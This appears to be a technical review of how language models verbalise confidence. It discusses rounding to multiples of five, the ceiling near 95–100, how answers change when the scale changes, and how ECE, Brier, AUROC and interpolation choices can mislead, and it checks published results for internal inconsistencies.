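Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale in Kumaran and colleagues' tests, although it favoured the upper end. The phrases don't explain this, because Gemma also had an AUROC of 0.73 when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100. Cacioli's seven small models, by contrast, mostly gave confidence ratings of 95 or higher.

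Model size is one possible explanation. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence changes less when the request is reworded, which fits the idea that they have a firmer estimate to report. But small models can give informative reports too. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B with the ten phrases and found an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC would have been 0.5 if the model had always chosen the same phrase. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size had an ECE of 0.647 on PopQA. The questions and prompts differed, and either could explain much of the gap.

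The studies of Gemma and of the smaller models also used different prompts. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its finished answer in a new prompt and explained the scale, while Cacioli used one short request and compressed models. A fair test of size would give several sizes of Gemma 3 the same questions and prompts.

The experiments on Gemma provide little evidence about models that always write 95, because copying activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one requires a model that sometimes reports low confidence. A model that always writes 95 might store a graded estimate at the line break and fail to use it, or it might store no such estimate.

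### Does the model use the information?

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In Gemma, for example, Kumaran and colleagues used probes to read confidence from the token after the line break, but steering or patching at that token had no effect on the confidence the model reported.

A model's decisions give better evidence that it uses this finer information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other large models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and asked the model for its confidence in a separate prompt. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer.

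The models declined to answer more often when their confidence had been low. This effect was about ten times as large as the effects of other factors the researchers considered, such as subject matter. Stated confidence helped predict these decisions even when the analysis included token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. It therefore reflected something that also affected the models' choices.

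Gemma declined to answer less often when researchers steered it toward high confidence and more often when they steered it toward low confidence. This is limited evidence that the steering direction represents confidence, because the researchers found it by comparing cases in which the best answer was far more probable than declining with cases in which the gap was small. Adding such a direction should reduce declining even if it represents only a preference for answering. The researchers also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the results cover only models that already declined more often.

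They found that token probability and stated confidence each capture only part of a richer internal state. This supports the second explanation for these large models, in which a graded estimate exists and some of it is lost when the model writes the number. The evidence is less complete for small models whose reports are nearly constant. Probes can predict how often these small models will succeed on a question, but the studies of them haven't shown that the models act on that information. If they do, a user might learn more by letting them decline than by asking for a percentage.

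## What happens when the scale or the answer format changes?

Changing the confidence scale is an easy way to test whether a model reports an estimate or repeats a familiar number. A model that is 95% sure should write 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, 19 on a scale from 0 to 20, and about 69 on a scale from 0 to 73. A model that is repeating a familiar number should keep writing 95, or some other round number, wherever the scale allows. The test needs no access to activations, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-5.2.

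Dai and Wang ran this test on the six models they had measured on the usual scale. They raised the lower end of the scale, moved both ends to odd places and varied the number of steps. The two ends kept their meanings, "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty", on every scale. To compare scales, they converted each report $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into a fraction:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c - l}{u - l}.$$

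### Raising the lower end

On a scale from 60 to 100, 95 means $(95-60)/40$, or 0.875. A model that adjusted correctly to this scale would write 98 where it would write 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, so numbers near 100 don't by themselves show that a model failed to adapt.

The spread of the reports is more informative. On the usual scale, the middle 90% of each model's reports spanned 7 to 12 points. Repeating the old numbers on the new scale would leave that span unchanged, and converting them correctly would shrink it to between 3 and 5 points. The actual span was only 1 to 3 points, near the top of the new scale, so the models neither repeated their old numbers nor converted them correctly.

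Calibration also got worse. ECE would have stayed the same if the models had converted their confidence correctly, but it rose for all six, from 0.08 to 0.16 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3-235B's ECE reached 0.21, which is what a model with its usual accuracy of 79% would get by writing 100 every time. The milder change to a scale from 20 to 100 had little effect. The models moved even closer to the top when the scale was narrower, which suggests that the ceiling effect isn't tied to particular numbers such as 90 and 95.

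### Scales with odd ends

Moving the ends of the scale to unusual numbers tests rounding more directly. The table gives the percentage of reports that were multiples of five. The last column gives the percentage that fell outside the 3-to-38 scale by more than 5% of its width.

| Model | 0–100 | 0–97 | 0–73 | 3–38 | Outside 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 58.3 | 8.6 |
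| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 93.8 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 88.7 | 85.3 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 12.9 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90.1 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.1 | 89.5 | 78.4 | 62.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.3 | 92.8 | 82.6 | 68.4 | 21.2 |
| If all values were equally common | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | |

The scale from 0 to 97 removes the number 100. On the usual scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4% of questions. If it had replaced those reports with 97, which the prompt defined as absolute certainty, its share of multiples of five would have dropped to about 28%. The share stayed at 93.8%. Instead of 97, Gemini must have mostly written 95 or another round number, or kept writing 100, which is too close to 97 to count as out of range.

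On the scale from 0 to 73, the models still chose multiples of five in 71% to 83% of reports. But only 2% to 6% of reports were clearly out of range, so the models had almost stopped writing 90 and 95. They had adapted to the new range and then rounded within it. This rounding changes their claims very little, since 70 on this scale means 96% and 69 means about 95%.

Models had more trouble with the scale from 3 to 38. Only seven of its 36 values are multiples of five, yet these made up 58% to 68% of reports. Up to a fifth of a model's reports were also out of range. Some of these may be 90s and 95s carried over from the usual scale, which would be the clearest sign of habit, but a report of 40 would also be out of range.

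Dai and Wang also looked at token probabilities in LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B as the models answered MMLU questions and gave their confidence on the usual scale. Among the five most likely tokens at the point where each model writes its confidence, multiples of five had 92.4% of the combined probability in Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. The preference for multiples of five is therefore present in the models' probabilities before the software picks a token.

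Random sampling reduced Maverick's rounding only a little, as it had GPT-5.2's. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, 81.4% of Maverick's reports on MMLU were multiples of five, compared with 88.7% when the software always chose the most likely token.

The researchers take the token result as evidence that rounding comes from how often numbers appear in pretraining text. This evidence is weak, because any cause of rounding, including later training, would affect the token probabilities in the same way.

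### Is a scale from 0 to 20 better?

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave better scores than 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Extra precision can't explain the gain, because the 0 to 20 scale has the same 21 levels as the multiples of five from 0 to 100, which the models were already using almost exclusively.

The new scale might still help by weakening the habit. People often say they are "95% sure" but rarely "19 out of 20 sure", so a model has fewer familiar phrases to repeat. The reports did become more varied. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's reports rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which is like going from about three equally common values to about seven.

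GPT-5.2 still rounded on the new scale, where 61.3% of its reports on MMLU were multiples of five. The scale has only five such values (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20), which correspond to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Rounding to them can move an estimate by up to 12.5 percentage points, five times the maximum on the usual scale.

More varied reports are useful only if the higher ones go with correct answers more often. AUROC would show this, but the researchers give it only for the usual scale. They do report that ECE was 0.02 to 0.04 lower on the scale from 0 to 20. Most of that gain may depend on how they grouped the answers, judging by two models on MMLU:

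| Model | Bins | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal number of answers | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal number of answers | 0.078 | 0.075 |

With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the improvement is only 0.003 for both models.

### The efficiency ratio

The main evidence for the scale from 0 to 20 is a score called metacognitive efficiency, which comes from signal detection theory, a branch of the psychology of perception. Suppose a model has to say whether each of many cities is a national capital. It says yes for 84% of the capitals (the hit rate, $H$) and for 16% of the other cities (the false-alarm rate, $F$). Psychologists measure how well the answers separate the two groups with

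$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here $d'$ is about $1 - (-1) = 2$. The calculation uses only the answers and ignores confidence.

A second quantity, meta-$d'$, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If the model's meta-$d'$ is 1.5, the efficiency ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1 means the confidence judgement uses all the information available, and a lower ratio means it uses only part of that information.

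Dai and Wang compute both terms of their ratio from the model's confidence. Their hit rate is the share of correct answers with confidence above a cut-off, and their false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. By their formulas, the two terms differ only in the cut-off, so if the cut-offs were the same, the ratio would be 1 whatever numbers the model wrote.

The standard $d'$ requires a choice between two options, so it couldn't be used for MMLU, which offers four, or GSM8K, which asks for a number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) concludes that meta-$d'$ can't be applied to open questions for this reason. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, agreed and removed the ratio from his study after using it in earlier versions. In his data, the ratio mostly reflected whether confidence varied more on right answers or on wrong ones.

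Dividing the published meta-$d'$ by the published ratio (meta-$d'$/$d'$) gives $d'$. For LLaMA-4-Scout, $d'$ was 2.00 on the usual scale and 1.87 on the scale from 0 to 20, although accuracy barely changed (72.0% and 72.6%). Scout's meta-$d'$ rose by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, while its ratio rose by 9%, from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the lower $d'$.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, comparing a compressed version of a model with the full-precision one on the same 3,000 questions. The ratio ranked the four subject areas in unrelated orders for the two versions, but AUROC ranked them in the same order. The ratio changed because $d'$ fell in some subjects and rose in others.

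The same weakness undermines what could have been a good test of understanding. Dai and Wang reversed the labels for GPT-5.2, so that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. A model that kept writing 95 would then have been reporting almost no confidence in most of its answers. GPT-5.2's ratio fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91. This could mean that the model reversed its numbers to match the new labels. It could also mean that the model ignored them, because both terms of the ratio could then have changed sign, and the ratio of two negative numbers is positive. Comparing the average confidence under each labelling would show which happened.

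For most of the other models, meta-$d'$ itself rose more than it did for Scout, so the scale from 0 to 20 may have a real but small advantage. If confidence on right and wrong answers followed normal curves of equal width, the increases in meta-$d'$ would correspond to AUROC gains of roughly 0.005 to 0.02.

A better experiment would keep the answers fixed and ask for confidence both as a whole number from 0 to 20 and as a multiple of five from 0 to 100. Both scales would have 21 equivalent levels, so any difference in AUROC would come from the numbers used to express them.

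### Decimals, integers and letters

A model may favor different values when it answers in decimals rather than percentages, even though 0.95 and 95% mean the same thing. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) compared percentages, decimals from 0 to 1, five letters and five phrases across 11 models and ten datasets. It found that calibration depended strongly on how the prompt asked for confidence.

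For smaller models, asking for the probability that the answer was correct, instead of a confidence score, helped most. That prompt also replaced percentages with decimals, so comparing it with the original prompt can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the scale. Larger models did best with a prompt that combined decimals, the probability wording, a longer explanation and five examples. With that prompt, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 points on average.

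Two other papers compared scales in side experiments, with no clear pattern. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested models that evaluate other models' answers and found better calibration with a scale from 0 to 100 than with one from 0 to 1. In *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Llama-3-8B did better on MMLU with whole numbers from 0 to 10, or with words, than with a number from 0 to 100. But Dai and Wang found almost no difference between the 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 scales for the instruction-tuned version of that model, with efficiency ratios of 0.70 and 0.71. The studies used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement. None gives a strong reason to prefer decimals to integers.

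### Ten categories and a missing answer

Replacing numbers with verbal categories removes multiples of five, so it could show whether the ceiling effect depends on numbers. Cacioli gave his seven small models ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", on the same 524 trivia questions he had used for percentages. He had predicted that at least two of the models whose percentages failed his validity checks would do better with categories. None did, and five of the seven models now answered only between 0.2% and 4.2% of the questions correctly, compared with between 59% and 76% when the prompt asked for a percentage.

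The prompt probably explains the collapse. As printed in the paper, it tells the model to classify its confidence according to how likely "the answer above" is to be correct, and to give no reasoning or explanation. It never asks for an answer, and no answer appears above it. A model that follows this instruction will name a category and stop, and the scoring program will mark the reply as wrong.

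Of the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B was right in 65% of its usable replies, but only 31% of its replies were usable. The corresponding figures for a version of DeepSeek-R1 were 25% and 14%. The paper's abstract says accuracy fell below 5% in six models, but its results show this for only five.

Cacioli acknowledges that the failure may be specific to this prompt and doesn't conclude that categories are inherently flawed. His experiment also provides little evidence about the ceiling effect. Most of the models almost never chose a category at the top of the scale, but they often had no answer to be confident about.

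The same kind of scale works when the model has an answer to rate. Kumaran and colleagues showed models their own earlier answers before asking them to choose one of ten similar phrases, so the words "the answer above" make sense in that procedure. Repeating Cacioli's test in two steps, first answering and then rating, would show whether small models still choose mostly the top category when they can see their answers.

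### From numbers to words and back

Words can express confidence only as finely as the model distinguishes between them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* by having 19 models translate numbers into words and back. They gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described that probability. Then, in a new prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked what number the phrase represented. A model might turn 83 into "very likely" and then turn "very likely" into 90, an error of 7 points. Each model made 150 such round trips.

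| Model | Average error (points) | Distinct numbers returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 |

Rounding whole numbers to the nearest five gives an average error of 1.2 points. Using words instead gave an error almost four times as large, even for the best model. A developer who switches from percentages to words to avoid round numbers will therefore usually lose precision.

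The smallest models did much worse. Four models, the last three in the table and Qwen 14B, had a larger average error than the roughly 25 points a model would get by ignoring the phrase and always answering 50. Returning few distinct numbers explains little of this, because a model that returned only eight could still keep its average error to about 3 points if it used them consistently. For Mistral 7B, Petridis and colleagues couldn't rule out that the returned numbers were unrelated to the original ones.

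These experiments gave the models the numbers, so they don't measure how well models judge their own answers. They do show that a small model's choice of "likely" over "very likely" may mean little, even if the model has a useful estimate internally. Smaller models also seem to make larger errors within the same family. The average error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano, though these models may also differ in their training.

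Even a consistent model can attach different probabilities to words than its readers do. On average, the models put "possible" at about 51%, while people in earlier studies put it at about 37%. The models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable". Researchers who use a list of human interpretations to convert a model's phrases into percentages, as Zhang and colleagues did for LLaMA-2, may therefore get a different percentage from the one the model would have given.

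## What can a calibration score show when most answers carry the same number?

Most comparisons between confidence scales and prompts rely on expected calibration error (ECE). When a model writes 95 after most of its answers, ECE can change a lot even if the model's judgement stays the same, and other common scores have similar weaknesses. The Brier score is a better starting point because it measures the error added by rounding and by the ceiling effect in the same units.

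### What rounding costs

The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome, so zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Rounding an honest probability to the nearest five points moves it by at most 0.025 in either direction. If all errors in that range are equally likely, rounding raises the Brier score by an average of

$$\frac{1}{0.05}\int_{-0.025}^{0.025} e^2\,de = \frac{0.05^2}{12} \approx 0.0002.$$

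A model that writes the same confidence $c$ every time loses far more. Let $p$ be its true chance of being right, which varies between questions, and $a$ its overall accuracy. Compared with reporting $p$ honestly, the constant report raises the Brier score by

$$\text{Var}(p) + (c-a)^2.$$

If the true chances are spread evenly from 40% to 100%, their variance is 0.03 and the accuracy is 70%. Writing 95% every time gives a mean squared error of 0.0925 against the true chances, more than 400 times the error from rounding. Writing 70% every time reduces ECE to zero, even though the mean squared error is still 0.03 because the stated confidence no longer separates easy questions from hard ones.

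To test how much precision matters in practice, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 human forecasts of political events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the scale into seven, three or two equal ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier score. The table shows the average increase in the score for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the best 2% in each year. The third column is the increase that the rounding formula predicts, with the width of the range in place of 0.05.

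| Ranges | Width (points) | Predicted increase in Brier score | All forecasters (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.0017 | 1.9 | 40.4 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.0093 | 11.8 | 236.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0208 | 31.4 | 562.0 |

The average Brier score for all forecasters was 0.153, so the formula predicts increases of about 1%, 6% and 14%. The measured increases are roughly twice as large, probably because many forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, far from the midpoint of a wide range. If the effect of rounding to five points were also twice the predicted size, it would raise the Brier score by about 0.3%. The exact figure can't be determined from these forecasts because 74% of them were already multiples of five.

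The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their original Brier scores were low, so even a small increase is a large percentage of the original. Their losses were also concentrated at the ends of the scale. With seven ranges, their Brier score rose by 86% for forecasts in the lowest and highest ranges but by only 2% for those in the middle range.

Rounding confidence to five points is most likely to matter near 100%. A user may care a lot about the difference between 98% and 100%, although writing 100 for 98 adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a single wrong answer at 100%, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. For most other purposes, the error from honest rounding is too small to explain why stated confidence works poorly.

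### A model that always says 90

A model that writes 90 after every answer can have a perfect or a terrible ECE, depending on the questions.

| Accuracy on the test (%) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

When every answer carries the same confidence, the AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair of correct and incorrect answers ties. The Brier score still improves as accuracy rises at a fixed high confidence, so it can't show on its own that the confidence fails to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

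Test builders can unintentionally change a model's ECE through their mix of questions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, but gets 95% of common facts and 55% of obscure ones right. On an even mixture, its accuracy is 75% and its ECE is 0.15. If seven out of eight questions are about common facts, its accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero. In both cases, its confidence on obscure facts is 35 points too high.

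Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make this argument formally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They point out that calibration is a property of a model and a test together, and that a model can be well calibrated on a whole test but badly calibrated on part of it. Their proof uses the part that contains only the wrong answers, which isn't a fair example, because even a forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time looks overconfident if only the misses are counted. Dividing the questions by topic or difficulty avoids this problem because it can be done without knowing the outcomes.

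Their experiments also show that a hard test can expose near-constant stated confidence. They gave a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The stated confidence was almost always close to 100%. The model's calibration error was 0.778, measured with a version of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap. A model that always writes 100 would get that score if it answered 22% of the questions correctly. The stated confidence scored very badly here, so the claim by Matta and colleagues that calibration error rewards this kind of saturation would hold only on an easy test.

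Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. A smaller comparison on 200 questions measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed with each other, instead of asking for a number. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with additional preference tuning had a calibration error of 0.325, compared with 0.365 for the model it was based on, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but someone who looked only at calibration would have preferred the model whose confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

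### How the top value limits ranking

When many answers share the highest confidence value, this limits how high AUROC can be, however well the model orders the remaining answers. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers, respectively, that have the highest value. Suppose we draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random.

With probability $1-p_0$, the wrong answer has a lower value, and in the best case the correct answer always beats it. With probability $p_0$, the wrong answer has the highest value. The correct answer can't beat it, and can only tie by having the highest value too, which happens with probability $p_1$ and counts as half. Adding the two cases gives

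$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-p_0) + p_0\,\frac{p_1}{2} = 1 - p_0\left(1-\frac{p_1}{2}\right).$$

If every answer has the highest confidence value, the shares of correct and wrong answers with that value are both 1, and the limit is 0.5. If 90% of correct answers have the highest value, the limit is 0.945 when 10% of wrong answers also have it and 0.725 when 50% do.

This formula can be used to check published results. The AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini 3.1 Pro already looked too high given its average results, and the separate tests make the conflict clearer. If a share $s$ of all answers has a stated confidence of 100 and a share $t$ of those is correct, then $p_1 = st/a$ and $p_0 = s(1-t)/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy.

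| Test | Answers at 100 (%) | Correct among those (%) | Correct overall (%) | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 83 | 82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 69.2 | 79 | 75 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA | 69.8 | 75 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

If ties count half, the score can't exceed 0.64 on any of the three tests, so an average of 0.79 is impossible. Rounding in the published accuracies can't explain the difference, since even the most favourable unrounded values keep all three limits below 0.66. If the software counted each tie as a success, the limits would be 0.79, 0.84 and 0.85, so a mistake in handling ties is one possible explanation.

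Qwen3-30B, whose most common value is also 100, has the same problem. Its limits are 0.66 on MMLU, 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.70 on TruthfulQA, but its published average is 0.74.

The limit is higher for a model whose most common value isn't the highest one it uses. GPT-5.2 mostly writes 95, so some of its correct answers could have 98 or 100. The only unavoidable loss is then half of the pairs that tie at 95, which makes the limit $1 - p_0p_1/2$, or about 0.93 for GPT-5.2. Its published AUROC of 0.88 is below this limit.

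### Few values can carry a lot of information

Confidence can be informative even if it takes only a few distinct values. A model that wrote 95 after every correct answer and 40 after every wrong one would use only two values, but its AUROC would be 1. A developer could send every answer marked 40 to a person and catch every mistake. If 60% of the answers were correct, ECE would be 0.19, which sounds poor, but relabelling 95 as 100 and 40 as 0 would reduce it to zero without adding any information.

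Wrong answers that share the top value with correct ones lower the maximum possible AUROC. The reduction is proportional to $p_0$, the fraction of wrong answers with that value. If no wrong answers have it, the maximum is still 1, even if every correct answer has it.

Merdjanovska and colleagues provide evidence that fewer confidence values can be just as useful. They asked Qwen3-32B to report its confidence in four text classification tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 100 and on a scale from 0 to 9. The five most common values made up 92% of reports on the longer scale and 99% on the shorter one. Yet the average accuracy that a user could get by rejecting uncertain answers hardly changed, at 0.713 on the longer scale and 0.716 on the shorter one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averages were also close, at 0.771 and 0.773.

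Automatic checks that screen confidence data before analysis can reject reports that help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli treats a model's reports as invalid if they contain fewer than three distinct values. That rule would reject reports from a model that marks every correct answer 95 and every wrong answer 40. A second rule rejects reports if more than 95% of them fall on the same side of 50. It would reject reports from a model that wrote 60 when it was doubtful and 95 when it was sure, even if every wrong answer was marked 60.

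Both rules worked reasonably well on the seven small models he tested, because the models' confidence reports were in fact poor. AUROC values ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and the models' slight ability to rank right answers above wrong ones came from the few answers below the ceiling. Still, comparing the shares of right and wrong answers that received the most common value would be a safer check than counting values or dividing the scale at 50.

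### Scores that depend on the calculation

When most confidence reports fall on a few numbers, moving a bin's edge can change expected calibration error (ECE) substantially, even if the model's answers and reports stay the same. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 40 right, then reports 95% on another 50 and gets them all right. It is overconfident by ten points on the first group and underconfident by five on the second. ECE is 7.5 points if the two groups fall in separate bins, but only 2.5 if they share one, because the errors partly cancel.

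With ten bins of equal width, 90 lies on the edge between two bins, and its bin depends on whether the code uses "greater than" or "at least". If 90 goes in the upper bin with the 95s, the mean confidence there is 0.925 and the accuracy is 0.90, so ECE is 0.025. If it goes in the lower bin, the errors of 0.10 for the 90s and 0.05 for the 95s no longer cancel, and ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.075$, three times as high.

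Real results also depend on the bins, as Dai and Wang's two ECE figures for GPT-5.2 on MMLU (0.082 and 0.051) showed. About 41% of the answers had a confidence of 95, enough to fill four of the ten bins when each bin holds the same number of answers. Because these answers all have the same confidence, it can't be used to decide which of them go in which bin, and a program may divide them by their order in the file.

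The number of bins also affects ECE. GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. The paper describes the difference between 10 and 20 bins as up to about 13%, but these figures give 24%. Splitting every bin in two cannot lower ECE on the same data, because it only removes chances for errors to cancel. Two studies that use different numbers of bins may therefore report different ECEs for a model from the same data.

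The choice of calculation can reverse the ranking of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied a score for systems that reject their least confident answers. To compute it, researchers raise the confidence cut-off step by step and plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. The score is the area under this curve, which equals the average accuracy over all rejection rates. By convention, accuracy counts as 1 when the system has rejected every answer.

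With only a few confidence values, the curve has only a few points, and the program has to fill the gaps. Linear interpolation connects the points with straight lines. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next available cut-off. The table shows both for five ways of measuring Qwen3-32B's confidence, averaged over the four classification tasks.

| Measure of confidence | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
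|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence for the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

Agreement among four samples drops from first place to last. Token probability takes so many different values that the method of filling gaps makes no difference. The researchers couldn't get token probabilities for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but agreement also fell from first place to last in that model, out of four.

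Linear interpolation can give the highest score to a useless report that states the same confidence for every answer. Random confidence scored 0.652 with stepwise interpolation, which suggests that Qwen3-32B got about 65% of the answers right. If the model had written 95 every time, the curve would have had only two points, an accuracy of 0.65 with nothing rejected and 1 with everything rejected. Linear interpolation between them gives an area of 0.825, higher than any method in the table. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.65, which is the accuracy a user relying on that constant confidence would get.

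The researchers found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier papers, which often used a general function from the software library scikit-learn to calculate the area under a curve. The function works as documented and causes little trouble when confidence takes many values, but old rankings that include stated confidence or small numbers of samples may need recalculating.

### Passing consistency tests by always saying 100

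Some researchers test whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability, which it can do without being calibrated. Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. The confidence in the full answer should equal the confidence in the first step multiplied by the confidence in the second, given that the first is right. A model that always gives 100% confidence passes this test perfectly, since $1 = 1 \times 1$.

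They compared the Qwen reasoning model's stated confidence with the agreement among 16 sampled answers.

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the multiplication rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| More confidence in the full question than in its second step alone (% of cases) | 4.9 | 31.0 |
| Average change when the question is reworded | 0.025 | 0.163 |
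| AUROC on SimpleQA | 0.559 | 0.825 |

Stated confidence looks much better on the first three rows, where lower is better, and much worse on the last. It hardly changed between questions, so there were few chances for violations. Some of the other measure's violations may be sampling noise, because a difference of one answer can count as a violation, as when 15 of 16 answers agree on the full question and 14 of 16 on its second step.

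One consistency test did detect the near-constant reports. The probabilities of different answers to the same question should add up to 1, because at most one can be correct. The total for stated confidence missed that value by an average of 5.055, so it was typically around 6, or 600%. A model can reach such a total by giving six different answers to one question over repeated attempts, each with about 100% confidence. This test is especially practical because it doesn't require the correct answers.

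### When no cut-off gives the wanted share

Suppose a company has 1,000 answers from a model and enough staff to check 200 of them. It wants to check the 200 answers with the lowest stated confidence and use the rest unchecked.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong answers | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 90 | 85 |
| 95 | 300 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 70 | 28 | 60 |
| 80 | 30 | 17 | 43 |

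Checking every answer below 95 would use only half the available staff time and catch 45 of the 210 mistakes. Checking every answer below 100 would catch 120 but require 400 checks, and there is no cut-off in between.

The company can fill the gap between cut-offs by checking a random 100 of the 300 answers given 95% confidence. This would catch about 25 more mistakes, for a total of 70. If the model could rank the answers in that group by how likely they are to be wrong, the same 100 checks might catch up to 75 of the group's mistakes instead of 25.

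The 90 mistakes among the answers given 100% confidence are a more serious problem. If the company needs 90% of the unchecked answers to be correct, no cut-off will achieve that, because even the strictest one leaves a set in which only 85% are correct. Picking answers from that set at random wouldn't raise the figure on average.

Merdjanovska and colleagues report a real example of the first kind of gap. Qwen3-32B classified 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next cut-off gave 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of the answers. A user who wanted 98% accuracy would have had to reject another 16% of all the answers, because the lower cut-off fell 0.1 percentage points short.

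Random choice would have helped here too. The published figures imply that about 140 answers lay between the two cut-offs, about seven of them wrong. Rejecting 22 of those 140 at random would have raised the expected accuracy to 98%, with only about 26% of all answers rejected. Stepwise interpolation is right for a system with a fixed cut-off, but it slightly underestimates the performance of one that can split ties at random.

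### What a study should report

Dai and Wang recommend looking at the distribution of confidence before interpreting any calibration score. A histogram is most useful when it shows correct and wrong answers separately, because the reader can then see whether most of the answers in the tall bar at 95 are correct. It also gives $p_1$ and $p_0$ directly. This doesn't take much data. When Cacioli randomly split his 524 questions in half, both halves led to the same verdict on all 14 combinations of model and answer format.

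A study should also list how many answers have each confidence value and how many of those are correct. With about 20 distinct values, these counts fit in a small table and no bins are needed. The table also shows which values the calibration error comes from. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE was 0.18. It marked 69.8% of its answers 100, and a quarter of those were wrong, so that one value contributed about $0.698 \times 0.25 = 0.17$, nearly all of the ECE.

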